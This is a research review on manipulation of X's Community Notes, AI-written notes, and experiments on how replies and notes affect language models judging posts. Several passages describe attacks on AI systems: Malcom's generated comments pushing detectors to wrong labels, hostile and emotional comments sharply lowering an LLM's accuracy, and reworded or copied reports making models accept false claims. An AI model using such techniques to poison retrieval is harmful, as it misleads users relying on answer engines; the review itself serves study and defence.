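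The number of notes that disappeared because of these accounts is harder to establish. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on politics and on influential accounts lose their status more often than others anyway, and notes on a prime minister's posts during an election fall into both groups. The best comparison would be with notes on the opposition leader's posts in the same weeks. Five votes could still have changed the outcome for notes that only just passed, and the identical wording makes it unlikely that the accounts acted independently.

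The group was trying to hide notes, so it did not need the kind of disguise that Selvam and colleagues studied. Indicator links the case to the simulations by Truong and colleagues, and one of those researchers, Alexander Stewart, told Indicator that X's algorithm is "bad at inferring people's bias". But the operation doesn't confirm the percentages from the simulations, because five accounts are a negligible share of X's raters. Their effect depended on their share of the ratings on each note they attacked.

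*Get Noted* (2025), the Columbia Journalism Review article about the Jacqueline Kennedy note, found at least twenty other occasions when the same Telegram channel, Shadow of Ezra, or another called The General openly asked subscribers to rate notes on their posts unhelpful. Such an appeal may be harder for software to detect than five accounts that always act together, because the people who respond are real, have their own rating histories and may never again rate the same note as each other. But only subscribers who are also registered contributors can take part, so an audience of 160,000 may produce very few ratings.

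### The defences X has added

After these cases, X announced in May 2025 that its algorithm could now detect coordination between the people who write notes and the people who rate them. When the algorithm finds suspicious patterns, it stops the ratings involved from helping a note gain helpful status, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). X said the check uses only public data and, unlike a hidden ban, has effects that anyone can see.

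Selvam and colleagues describe how X's other checks would affect synthetic consensus. Requiring a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side does little, because the coordinated accounts have already taken up positions on both sides. Excluding the most active raters works better against people who reuse their accounts many times, as does searching for groups that keep rating the same notes alike, since X can then discard all their ratings. These checks therefore work better against a long campaign than against a group that wants to change one important note, perhaps on the day before an election.

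In response to the study, X added a check that doesn't depend on recognising the group. X already asks randomly chosen contributors to rate particular notes. The algorithm now calculates a separate score from those ratings alone, and X does not show the note if this score differs too much from its ordinary one. A group can still rate any note, but it can't choose which notes X asks its members to rate. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, the group would need roughly a hundred times as many accounts.

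That hundredfold increase is a calculation, and the study doesn't report how many manipulated notes the new check has stopped or how many good ones it has delayed. As described, the check can only prevent a note from appearing, so it doesn't help an accurate note that a group has voted down. The same is true of the May 2025 update, as X describes it. Discarding the ratings of suspicious groups could address both problems. But X's newer defences seem to have dealt mainly with false notes, while the cases that journalists have documented were attempts to hide notes.

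These defences have had very little independent testing. X publishes its code, so outsiders could run the whole system on past ratings with simulated attackers added. But Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully reproduce X's operating conditions, such as the timing of updates. A realistic test on the live site would break X's rules and possibly show false notes to the public. The 10.7% and 12% figures are best understood as measurements of the formula, and nobody has published an equivalent figure for the complete system.

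### The effort compared with planting a comment

Publishing a false note takes far more work than planting a comment like the one in the Cornell Tech experiment, which would take one Reddit account and moderators who don't notice the comment. Faking consensus among raters takes several accounts that meet X's age and phone-number requirements and have suitable rating histories.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that changing one note's score costs about $30, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month. The estimate leaves out the six-month wait and the work of building up the rating histories, but the cost alone would not deter a company or a campaign. Random sampling at 1% would raise the estimate to around $3,000, still affordable for a political campaign but probably not for someone selling a skin spray.

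Hiding a note is cheaper because the account owners can vote according to their real views. Five existing members of the programme could try it for free, though they might not succeed.

Someone who manipulates notes also leaves more evidence than someone who manipulates Reddit votes. X publishes the ratings, so journalists and researchers can look for groups that vote together, while Reddit publishes nothing comparable about who voted for a comment. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the number of notes published about one side, which coordinated raters caused in their simulations. This would require first sorting the notes by side without relying on X's algorithm, because manipulation also makes the algorithm's estimates of viewpoint less accurate.

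### When an answer engine reads the notes

A false note on X normally misleads only people who see the post, but an answer engine can pass it on to many others. Suppose a water company correctly posts that a boil-water notice is still in force, and a group gets a note published saying the notice ended yesterday. A resident who doesn't use X might ask an answer engine about the notice and be told that the company's post is out of date. The resident would not see the note, its link or the angry replies beneath the post.

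New raters might bring the note down within hours, but that wouldn't correct an answer the resident had already read. Grok cited the note on the fake airport video almost at once, and it could repeat a false note just as quickly.

When a group hides an accurate note, the effect is harder to notice because the answer lacks a correction and the resident can't tell that there ever was one. A reader on X could still see people objecting in the replies, but an engine that had retrieved only the post would have no sign of a problem.

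Adding false notes to true posts and hiding notes on false posts also affect the evidence differently. Suppose that manipulators got false notes onto another 1% of the true posts in Wack and Warren's data, raising the share with a note from 1.6% to 2.6%. The likelihood ratio of a displayed note would fall from 4.4 to 2.7. If a post was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, a note would raise the chance that it was false to 73% instead of 81%. If manipulators instead hid a quarter of the notes on false posts, the ratio would fall only to 3.3, and the chance that such a post was false when it had no note would rise only from 48.6% to 49.1%.

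These figures are averages, but manipulators choose their targets. A company might pay to put a false note on a post that warns about the safety of its product, but hardly anyone would pay to put one on a post about a lost dog. An engine should therefore put less trust in the agreement behind a note when somebody would gain from faking it.

Opening the note's source catches careless notes and also protects against faked agreement, because a group that controls some of the raters can't change the water company's website. If the page supports the note, it matters much less whether the ratings were honest.

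## Community Notes written by AI

In September 2026, six AI accounts run by X wrote 55% of the Community Notes that X showed. An answer engine that cites a note as the judgement of ordinary users may therefore be citing another language model, whose evidence may be a few posts on X.

The September figures come from *Briefing*, an article by DiResta (2026) for Indicator. The six accounts also wrote more than 90% of all notes from AI writers. In May, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors had written 50.3% of the visible notes, and described the people behind such bots as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Outsiders did not know who ran the six accounts until September, when X's staff revealed their involvement by publishing a paper about the Community Writer, their name for the software behind the accounts.

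### How the Community Writer works

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) covers 2 to 29 June 2026, when the team stopped updating the software to measure it.

X gives AI writers posts in four feeds, sorted by how strongly users seem to doubt each post. A single sign of doubt, such as a reply asking "@grok is this true?", can put a post in the largest feed, which averages 24,389 posts a day. The smallest feed has 428 a day, all with several explicit requests for a note. Those requests take time to arrive, so the typical post is ten hours old when it reaches the smallest feed and three hours old when it reaches the largest. A model then estimates which posts are likely to get a note that raters find helpful, and it keeps only 17% of the posts in the largest feed.

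Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts. Both can search X and the wider web, open pages and view images and video. One is the ordinary Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, has had extra training to write notes people will find helpful, using Community Notes data that includes what people found helpful in the past. Its prompt also lists the sources users suggested most often when they requested a note, which are links to other posts on X.

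Either model may decline to write anything. Otherwise each produces up to three drafts, and another model picks the best from each set. The drafts then have to get past several "rejectors":

- One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful.
- Another compares the draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed, to avoid repeating a mistake.
- If the post contains a picture or video, a third examines screenshots of the cited pages. A note claiming that a photograph is old must link to the same photograph in its original setting.
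- For a revised note, a fourth checks that the changes are worth asking people to rate.

After the Community Writer submits a note, human contributors rate it in the usual way. Another model checks the ratings every 60 seconds and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It can delete a note after only three ratings if its confidence is very high.

The paper's counts for each stage add up to about 240,000 drafts by the Community Writer in June, 40,000 submissions and 3,600 notes shown. Its notes made up 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown. They received 55% of the views of shown notes but 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a shown note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones.

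Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but on others perhaps nobody would have written a note at all. X was showing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, so AI writers have probably added a good deal of coverage. (NewsGuard's count of midterm posts, of which 93.1% had no note, came after that increase.)

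### Notes that people and Grok write together

In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok writes the first draft of a note, according to *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (Engadget). When an experienced note writer flags a post, the system fetches the post, its comments and any existing notes. Contributors then rate the draft and suggest changes, and the model decides whether to revise it.

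*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of Collaborative Notes up to 5 May. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or added context, and it rarely adopted opinions about whether the post deserved a note. Ratings improved most after someone had disputed the draft's main claim, which is encouraging for crowd corrections, although the result rests on only 285 revisions. Collaborative Notes reached helpful status less often than notes by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

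### Do raters prefer AI notes?

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is the most careful comparison. The two MIT researchers ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok gathered evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether to write a note and, if so, wrote it. The researchers used 108,169 ratings to compare the AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

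X showed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes. On posts with both kinds, however, two-thirds of the human notes came first, and earlier notes collect more ratings, which raises their scores. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, but this small advantage made no clear difference to how many notes would have passed.

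Li and Bakker report that AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum, but the advantage was very small among right-leaning raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.01 for them, compared with about 0.10 for centrist and left-leaning raters.

A much larger study, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found a much larger advantage for AI notes. It comes from R Street, an American think tank that favours limited regulation, and covers all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which AI wrote 31,464. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. R Street also calculated a "verdict success rate", the share approved among notes that raters had either approved or rejected. It was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes.

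However, the two groups of notes were on different posts, because AI writers could work only on posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post. About 18% of the human notes classed the post as not misleading, an option AI writers didn't have. Only a fifth of the AI notes had received a verdict. Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer, so the real advantage is probably closer to what they found.

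AI notes also seem to have become less successful as their numbers grew. DiResta reports that raters found about 9% of the notes from X's own accounts helpful, counting those that the software deleted. Some of the most prolific human writers have a higher rate.

### Why a helpful rating is not an accuracy check

Neither study had experts check whether the notes were true. R Street uses raters' verdicts to measure quality, so it doesn't show how often raters approve a mistake. Li and Bakker's closest evidence is the "incorrect" tag, which raters can add when they find a note less than fully helpful. Raters chose it in 24.0% of such ratings for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters complained less often about bias and poor sources in AI notes than in human notes.

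The well-known 97.5% accuracy figure for Community Notes comes from notes about vaccines written before the end of 2023. X accepted its first AI writer in September 2025, so the figure may not apply to AI-written notes.

Raters' approval may also be a poorer guide to accuracy when an AI writes the note. A volunteer's calm tone and good sources suggest that the volunteer took some care. CN Grok's training rewards notes that people will like, so it can learn to produce the same signs even when its research was poor. Raters who rely on those signs would then approve more mistakes. Nobody has measured whether this happens. The rejectors may prevent some of it, especially the one that looks at the cited pages, but that one examines only notes on posts with media.

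The best evidence for the AI notes concerns their sources. In Li and Bakker's data, 7.7% of AI notes cited Reuters, compared with 1.6% of human notes. The AI notes' sources averaged 3.48 on a five-point scale of factual reporting, and the human notes' sources averaged 3.21. Those ratings covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% in human notes, because the list of rated sources leaves out social media posts, among other things. A note can also cite a reputable source that doesn't support it, as experts found with some health notes.

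AI writers are worse than human writers at recognizing when a post needs no correction. In R Street's data, raters gave "note not needed" as a reason in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI writer explained where a meme character came from under a post that was only a joke. An answer engine that read such a note without the post might conclude that someone had made a false claim.

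### What AI note writers can't open

Even a careful AI writer may be unable to reach the best source. Some government websites block DiResta's election bot. Officials also sometimes explain an incident on Facebook or X. A person can read those posts, but Facebook restricts automated reading, and the bot would have to pay for access to X.

The bot depends on journalists and fact-checkers. When a rumour is about a presidential election, this may delay the bot's note by only a few hours, and a good reporter will have checked the facts independently. But there may be no reporter covering a rumour about one polling station. The officials who know what happened there are also busy running the election that day, so the accurate explanation may not be online yet.

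The Community Writer has an advantage here because it can search all public posts on X, including any in which an official has answered a rumour. But government websites that block DiResta's bot may well block the Community Writer too. The easiest evidence to get would then be posts on X, some by the official and some by people repeating the rumour.

In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung planned to make an independent AI note writer search with keywords instead of the post's own text, because that text often confused or biased the model. A search that copies a false post's wording can easily return other copies of the same claim.

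People who write notes depend on X even more. In Li and Bakker's data, 18.7% of human notes linked to X, compared with 4.2% of the AI notes. And 2.6% of the human notes linked to Grok's pages on X, so even a note with a human author may pass on a model's answer. (Li and Bakker's figure for AI notes describes their own writer, and the Community Writer may cite X more often.)

### One claim round the loop

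Suppose a water company posts on X that its boil-water notice is still in force. A false correction could develop as follows.

1. A resident misreads an announcement about a neighbouring town and posts that the notice ended on Monday. Two neighbours repeat this in their own words.
2. Someone asks "@grok is this true?" under the company's post, which puts it in a feed for AI writers. Another user requests a note and suggests a neighbour's post as a source.
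3. An AI writer tries the company's website, which blocks it. It searches X, finds three people who agree, and drafts a note saying that the notice ended on Monday, with a link to the neighbour's post.
4. Raters who disagree about politics have no particular reason to disagree about tap water. Enough of them find the note clear and helpful, and X shows it.
5. Grok cites the note when the next person asks, and a local blog reports that Community Notes has corrected the water company.

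An answer engine that searches for the notice may now find six items that contradict the company.

| Item | Where its information came from |
|---|---|
| Resident's post | A misread announcement |
| First neighbour's post | The resident's post |
| Second neighbour's post | The resident's post |
| Community Note | A neighbour's post |
| Grok's reply | The note |
| Blog article | The note |

All six depend on one resident, who was wrong. The company is the only other source, and the only one with direct knowledge.

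Counting the items separately would make the engine far too confident that the company's post was false. Suppose the post had a 10% chance of being false beforehand, and each contradiction had a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the invented example of replies saying "this is false". One contradiction would raise the chance to 25%. If the engine treated six as independent, their ratios would multiply to 729 and raise the chance to nearly 99%. Because all six repeat the same mistake, the engine would wrongly tell residents to drink the water.

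Nobody has documented a claim that went through all of these steps, but several of the links are real. Grok began citing the note on the fake airport video within a minute, some notes on the Spencer Pratt rumour cited Grok, and requests to Grok help decide which posts AI note writers receive. Collaborative Notes add another possible link, since the model processes the comments before it drafts a note. An engine that uses both a thread and a Collaborative Note about it may count the same comment twice.

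An engine could identify AI authors from a label in X's public enrolment records, as R Street did. But the label wouldn't reveal a person who had copied Grok's answer, or show where a model got its facts. To trace those facts, the engine has to follow the links. In the example, the note leads to a neighbour's post that cites no source, so the note adds nothing to what the resident wrote.

### How much human raters can fix

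X replies that AI may write notes, but people still decide which ones appear. Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include X staff, made this the central principle of their case for AI writers in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Miller and colleagues repeat it. AI notes go through the same scoring as human ones. Keith Coleman of X told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number that appear.

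A slanted AI note would still need support from raters on both sides, which is a good answer to the fear that X could use its own bots to put its opinions under people's posts. Raters also stop plain mistakes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that wrongly said an incident in September 2025 took place after Donald Trump's presidency had ended. Raters kept the note from appearing.

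The reply does much less to address circular evidence. People who approve of a note are giving their opinion of it, and all ten may have done so without looking at any new facts. If one of the raters in the example lived in the town and had phoned the water company that morning, that rater would be a real second source. A rater who opened the link and saw only a neighbour's post could also have voted the note down. The ratings don't record whether anyone did either, so an engine can't assume that someone did.

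Raters can also choose only from the notes they see. In June the Community Writer's models discarded about 200,000 of their 240,000 drafts before anyone could rate them. Most of those drafts may have deserved to be discarded, but the models select posts and drafts partly by predicting what raters will approve, so an accurate note on a subject that divides raters would score badly. If such a note is submitted anyway, the deletion model can remove it after a few hostile ratings. If AI writers learn to avoid divisive claims for these reasons, the absence of a note on an election rumour will be even weaker evidence that the rumour is true than it is now.

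The vote also doesn't stop every mistake from spreading. An AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the note that falsely dated a clip of a Boston protest to 2017, a claim Ted Cruz repeated. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* had ranked that bot first in the programme. The bot later posted a correction, but screenshots had already spread.

An answer engine can still use an AI-written note that raters have approved. It should describe the note as one that X's raters found helpful, without suggesting that users wrote or researched it. If the note links only to another post on X, the engine should look for the original source of the claim and count everyone who repeated it as that same source.

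## Experiments on whether replies and notes make AI judgements more accurate

Few experiments have given a language model real replies or notes and compared its accuracy with and without them. Reading comments seems to have made older detectors somewhat more accurate. Recent tests mostly measure the damage from hostile comments, which is large. In experiments on conflicting sources, some models were far more likely to accept a false claim after reading three copies of it than after reading one.

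### How often replies correct false posts

*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the often-repeated figure that 99.3% of misleading posts on X receive a debunking comment within two hours. The study analysed 2.2 million comments on 1,841 posts with displayed notes. (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* repeats the figure but describes the data as 2.2 million posts.) A comment counted as fact-checking if it disputed the post and gave a reason or some evidence, so a bare "fake news!" did not qualify. Users typically posted the first such comment after six minutes, while contributors typically wrote the first note after 9.7 hours.

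To see whether other posts also attract such comments, the researchers collected 100 posts with notes that X had never displayed and 100 with no notes or note requests.

| Posts | Fact-checking comment within two hours | Typical number after 9.7 hours | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note displayed | 99.3% | 15.5 | 15.1% |
| Note written but never displayed | 88.1% | 6 | 20.1% |
| No note or request | 79.4% | 4 | 1.5% |

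Nearly four in five ordinary posts also had a fact-checking comment. Nobody checked whether the ordinary posts were true. If they all were, the likelihood ratio of having such a comment would be only 1.25, so finding one would raise the chance that a post is false from 50% to 56%. The ratio in the invented example of replies saying "this is false" was 3.

The share of comments that dispute the post looks more useful, since it was ten times as high for posts with displayed notes as for ordinary posts. But it was even higher for posts whose notes were never displayed, and some of those posts may be true. A high share therefore shows that people dispute a post, but not who is right. These shares also depend heavily on the largest threads.

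A lack of corrections is weak evidence that a post is accurate. Only 0.7% of the posts with displayed notes had no fact-checking comment after two hours, compared with 20.6% of ordinary posts. But the posts with displayed notes averaged about 1,200 comments each, and they were in the study because contributors had already noticed them. A false post with five replies, or one that only believers have read, could easily have no correction. Other things being equal, posts about finance drew about 31% fewer fact-checking comments, so a lack of corrections under an investment tip is even weaker evidence.

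Some of the comments in the table aren't corrections. A language model sorted them, and its scores on a test set of 100 comments imply that it flagged 18 as corrections, of which human readers agreed with 12. At that error rate, a thread with hundreds of comments can easily contain one that was wrongly flagged. Zhang, Shi and colleagues also ran a stricter check that counted only comments linking to a fact-checking site. They found such comments on 359 of the 1,841 posts, about one in five, and half of these comments came after someone had written the first note.

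The classifier detects whether a reply tries to correct the post, not whether the reply is accurate, so even a detailed correction it identifies can be wrong. The researchers warn that people could flood a post about a real violent event with plausible claims that it is fake, much as some users did with the footage from Minab.

Replies may still reach posts that notes miss. Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) compared Community Notes with "snoping", replying to a post with a link to a professional fact-check. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, they found that snoping is often faster and that note writers concentrate more on influential accounts. Snopers and note writers rarely assessed the same post, but they usually agreed when they did. This agreement applies only to replies that cite a professional fact-check, which most replies don't do.

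### Replies that repeat the false claim

When an engine reads comments to check a post that is wrong, it may find comments that support the mistake. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast-cancer videos in TikTok's search results, found misinformation in the comments under 35.9% of misleading videos and 9.7% of the others.

That is a likelihood ratio of 3.7, better than the ratio for corrective comments on X. But an engine can use this signal only if it can detect the misinformation in the comments, in which case it could probably assess the video directly. An engine that can't detect it will receive a misleading video along with comments from several people who agree with it.

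### Detectors built to read comments

Before large language models were common, researchers trained specialised programs to sort real news from fake, and several used the comments as well as the article. The best known is dEFEND, which Kai Shu and colleagues published in 2019. It uses co-attention, a technique for learning which parts of an article and which comments matter in relation to each other.

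Zhang, Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors that read both articles and comments caught more fake stories than detectors that read only articles. In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) gave the detector dEFEND the first ten comments on each story and measured its accuracy at 76% on celebrity news and 78% on rumours about breaking events. They didn't test it without comments, so these figures don't show how much the comments added.

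One detector read only comments, not articles. It was right 65% of the time on celebrity news and 61% on breaking events. Labelling every story in those datasets "real" would have been right about 60% and 64% of the time, so comments alone helped this detector little or not at all. A similar detector that also read the article's text reached 70% and 71%.

Le and colleagues mainly set out to fool such detectors. Their program, Malcom, learns to write comments that suit the article's subject, read like ordinary comments and push a detector towards a chosen label. On average, it got five detectors to label stories "real" about 94% of the time. When people were shown one comment by Malcom and one by a person, they picked out the machine's comment 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

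The 94% figure overstates the attack's effect, because detectors label many stories "real" anyway. For dEFEND, the rate rose from a baseline of 65% to 91% on celebrity news, and from 54% to 76% on breaking events. These figures also come from the easiest conditions for the attack, a new story with no other comments. When a story already had up to 20 genuine comments, Malcom could still succeed at least 80% of the time against one detector, but it needed about two malicious comments for every five genuine ones.

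In a much cruder attack, copying a genuine comment from a related story got dEFEND to label 80% of the celebrity stories "real". An attacker therefore did not need a sophisticated text generator, and today's language models have made good ones available to anyone.

### Language models given hostile comments

In *CogniDir*, the closest recent test, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave four language models posts with comments and asked whether each post was real or fake. They used two datasets from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and RumourEval-19, an English dataset of rumours. They then added malicious comments written by other language models.

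One example was a genuine post in which a local health bureau reported no new respiratory cases that week. One commenter claimed to have seen 47 cases reported on the hospital's WeChat account. Another argued that the bureau would not still recommend masks if there were no cases, and a third cited a friend at the hospital who said officials were hiding deaths.

The researchers report macro-F1, which averages a model's scores on real and fake posts and runs from 0 to 1. The table shows results for dEFEND and Qwen2.5-32B, the largest language model they tested.

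| System and dataset | Original comments | Hostile comments added | After training on hostile comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Weibo16 | 0.831 | 0.282 | 0.716 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Weibo20 | 0.823 | 0.367 | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RumourEval-19 | 0.553 | 0.343 | 0.412 |
| dEFEND, Weibo16 | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| dEFEND, Weibo20 | 0.884 | 0.557 | 0.585 |
| dEFEND, RumourEval-19 | 0.648 | 0.407 | 0.687 |

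Qwen's score of 0.282 is about what a program would get on that test by calling every post fake. The older, specialised detector held up better on all three datasets. In tests of another detector, hostile comments turned correct answers into wrong ones, making real posts look fake and fake posts look real. Emotional comments did more harm than comments with invented facts or faulty logic, so a checker that looks only for false statements in comments would miss the most harmful kind.

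These results show how much hostile comments can hurt, but the main comparison doesn't include Qwen's score from the posts alone. If that score was 0.80, genuine comments improved it very little, while reading comments at all created the risk that hostile ones would lower it a lot. If it was 0.60, reading comments would be easier to justify. The test sets were also small, with only 55 posts in the English one, and Qwen2.5-32B is far weaker than the models behind leading answer engines in late 2026.

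The clearest before-and-after comparison for Community Notes still comes from the fake airport video, which Grok rejected more reliably after the note appeared. That note was accurate, so nobody knows how Grok would have responded to a false one.

### What models find convincing

Much of the work on conflicting sources starts from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024). The researchers collected web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and it had to choose between them. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these comparisons that it won.

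Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a line at the top saying the text was about the question raised a paragraph's win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect on the win rate and sometimes lowered it. A forum thread whose title repeats the user's question already has this advantage, while an official notice may lack it because it uses quite different words.

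The models' input included no web addresses or dates, and the newest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. But the preference for relevance fits the Cornell Tech experiment, in which a planted sentence could get an invented restaurant into a report without any evidence that the restaurant existed.

*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) tested models on more than 10 million misleading texts. The models were vulnerable to texts that conflicted with their stored knowledge, and a text's narrative style also affected them. They did better when they could compare competing texts. An answer engine that retrieves a doubtful comment should therefore look for a page that contradicts it before judging it.

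### Do models discount a text from a social media user?

Later research restored information about the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality. Each table was attributed to an invented government office, newspaper, private person or social media user. The social media users had names modelled on Reddit's suggested usernames, such as @GrantedMortal7505.

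The researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose each answer when neither table had a source. They then added the sources and measured the change. They showed every table in both positions because models tend to favour one position.

Overall, the models ranked government offices first, newspapers second, and private persons and social media users last, so they did discount social media users when an institution disagreed. But every model also favoured a table from any type of named source over one marked "No source available". A username can therefore make a claim more convincing than no label would, even though anyone can create a username. Models also favoured accounts with more followers, and a company can buy followers.

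When the researchers added "can't be answered" as an option, most models still usually picked a side, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question. An answer engine that behaved this way would give a firm answer when it should report a disagreement.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor test of how it will behave. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their choices in 195 cases, and in 38 of them the two were clearly opposed. Wan and colleagues found little connection between how convincing models rated a paragraph and how often they sided with it over a competing paragraph.

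### Do models count copies as confirmation?

The preference for institutions disappeared when the social media table was repeated in full. All 13 models sided with the users against the government when two different users gave identical tables. They did the same when both tables came from a single user, so the effect did not depend on having more than one user.

Merging the copies into one table that listed both users as its sources nearly solved the problem. The models then still favoured the government's version. Naming the second user in the merged table shifted the result by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 34 when the table appeared twice.

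*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested the effect of repetition using short news reports. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so the models couldn't check the claims against what they had learned in training. The table shows how many of the claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies labelled as one source |
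|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The copies carried the names of three invented news outlets. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Using different outlet names therefore made the same text more convincing. Different usernames on a forum might have the same effect, but the researchers did not test that.

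Identical copies had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, and its rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. A language model can reword a comment in a second, so resistance to identical copies is little protection against an organised seller. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, and the experiment does not show why.

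Labelling the copies as reprints of one wire story had no clear effect on Llama or phi4. With the label, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, true or false. A reprinted story still has one source, and the model had accepted 64% of false claims from a single unlabelled report, so it apparently treated the label as a warning against the story. An engine that labelled three neighbours' posts as copies of one resident's might therefore reject the resident's report even if it was accurate.

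### Leaving crowd text out

The simplest design is to exclude all crowd text. In the Cornell Tech experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that this blocked the planted text but slightly lowered the quality of the reports.

Tong and colleagues give some support for excluding comments when a model has to judge a post's accuracy. Hostile comments can't reduce the accuracy of a model that never reads them. But that model also can't use a reply that links to the original clip, and neither experiment measured how many correct answers an engine would lose that way. Exclusion is easiest to justify for questions that official pages answer well. For a question such as how to cancel a gym membership, it would remove comments from people who know the answer.

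### Labelling and weighting

Telling a model where a claim comes from has had mixed results. It helps when there is a better source to prefer, but it can also make an unsupported comment look more credible than anonymous text. A table listing the origin of each report sometimes worked better than an explicit note. In Metales and colleagues' test, such a table cut the share of false claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted from 100% to 49%, but phi4 still accepted 88%.

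In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, telling models to judge sources by credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore a model's original ranking. Additional training worked better. When the researchers trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and combined this with an instruction about credibility, the effect of repetition fell by 78% in conflicts between a government office and a social media user. The test used invented facts in neat tables, and nobody knows how well the training would work on a Reddit thread full of jokes and partial quotations.

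Giving institutions a fixed advantage has a drawback that these experiments were not designed to measure, because the facts were invented and neither side was right. In real threads, the institution is sometimes wrong or out of date. For example, a resident with brown tap water knows about a problem that the water company may not report on its website until the next day. Schuster and colleagues also point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that individuals are sometimes more credible.

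### Merging copies

Merging has better evidence than labelling because it changes the model's input and doesn't depend on how the model interprets a label. Metales and colleagues grouped reports with similar text and showed the model only the earliest from each group. In a simulation with verbatim copies, four models accepted false claims 10 to 24 percentage points less often when reports were merged. They also accepted true claims slightly less often, by at most 4.2 points.

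The detector compared the text of articles, and it caught none of the 600 that three language models had rewritten. The researchers therefore added a test that measured what share of a report's names, dates, figures and quotations were missing from an earlier, similar report. If the share was below 40%, they counted the report as a copy.

This test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. With both detectors running on 15,084 real news articles that contained inserted claims, phi4 accepted 9% of the false claims spread by copying and 14% of those spread by rewriting, down from roughly 60%. Adding invented details to each rewrite raised phi4's acceptance of the rewritten claims to 34%. The test recognised only 17% of articles that human journalists had reworked from the same wire story or press release.

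The test would work less well on replies than on news articles. It treats any text without names, dates or figures as a copy, so it would discard a neighbour's "still brown here too" even though that neighbour had looked at a different tap. It would also miss a group of sellers who each invent their own story, since none copies another. Merging can remove repeated evidence, but an engine still has to judge whether the remaining reports are true.

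### Using replies to start a search

Zhang, Shi and colleagues recommend treating replies as an early warning that a post needs checking, in other words as tips.

Running an extra search whenever a post has a fact-checking comment would save little work, though. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are false, and that false posts attract such comments as often as the posts with displayed notes did, and the others as often as the ordinary posts did. The engine would then search for 99 of the false posts and 714 of the others, skipping fewer than one post in five. Searching only when a large enough share of comments dispute the post should do better, but the study doesn't report how many false posts this would miss.

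The content of a reply is probably more useful than its presence. A reply stating that a video shows Beirut in 2020 gives the engine a place and date to search for. Several replies with the same link can lead to a good source, even though they count as only one reply.

Some evidence suggests that search helps. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) asked a Llama model whether 7,000 headlines contained misinformation. Without outside evidence, the model correctly identified 53% of the false headlines and 69% of the true ones. With evidence retrieved by search, it identified 99.8% and 85%. The likelihood ratio of its "misinformation" verdict rose from 1.7 to 6.8, far above the 1.25 for a corrective comment. However, the test did not involve replies, and a headline that professionals have already checked is much easier to judge than a rumour that began an hour ago.

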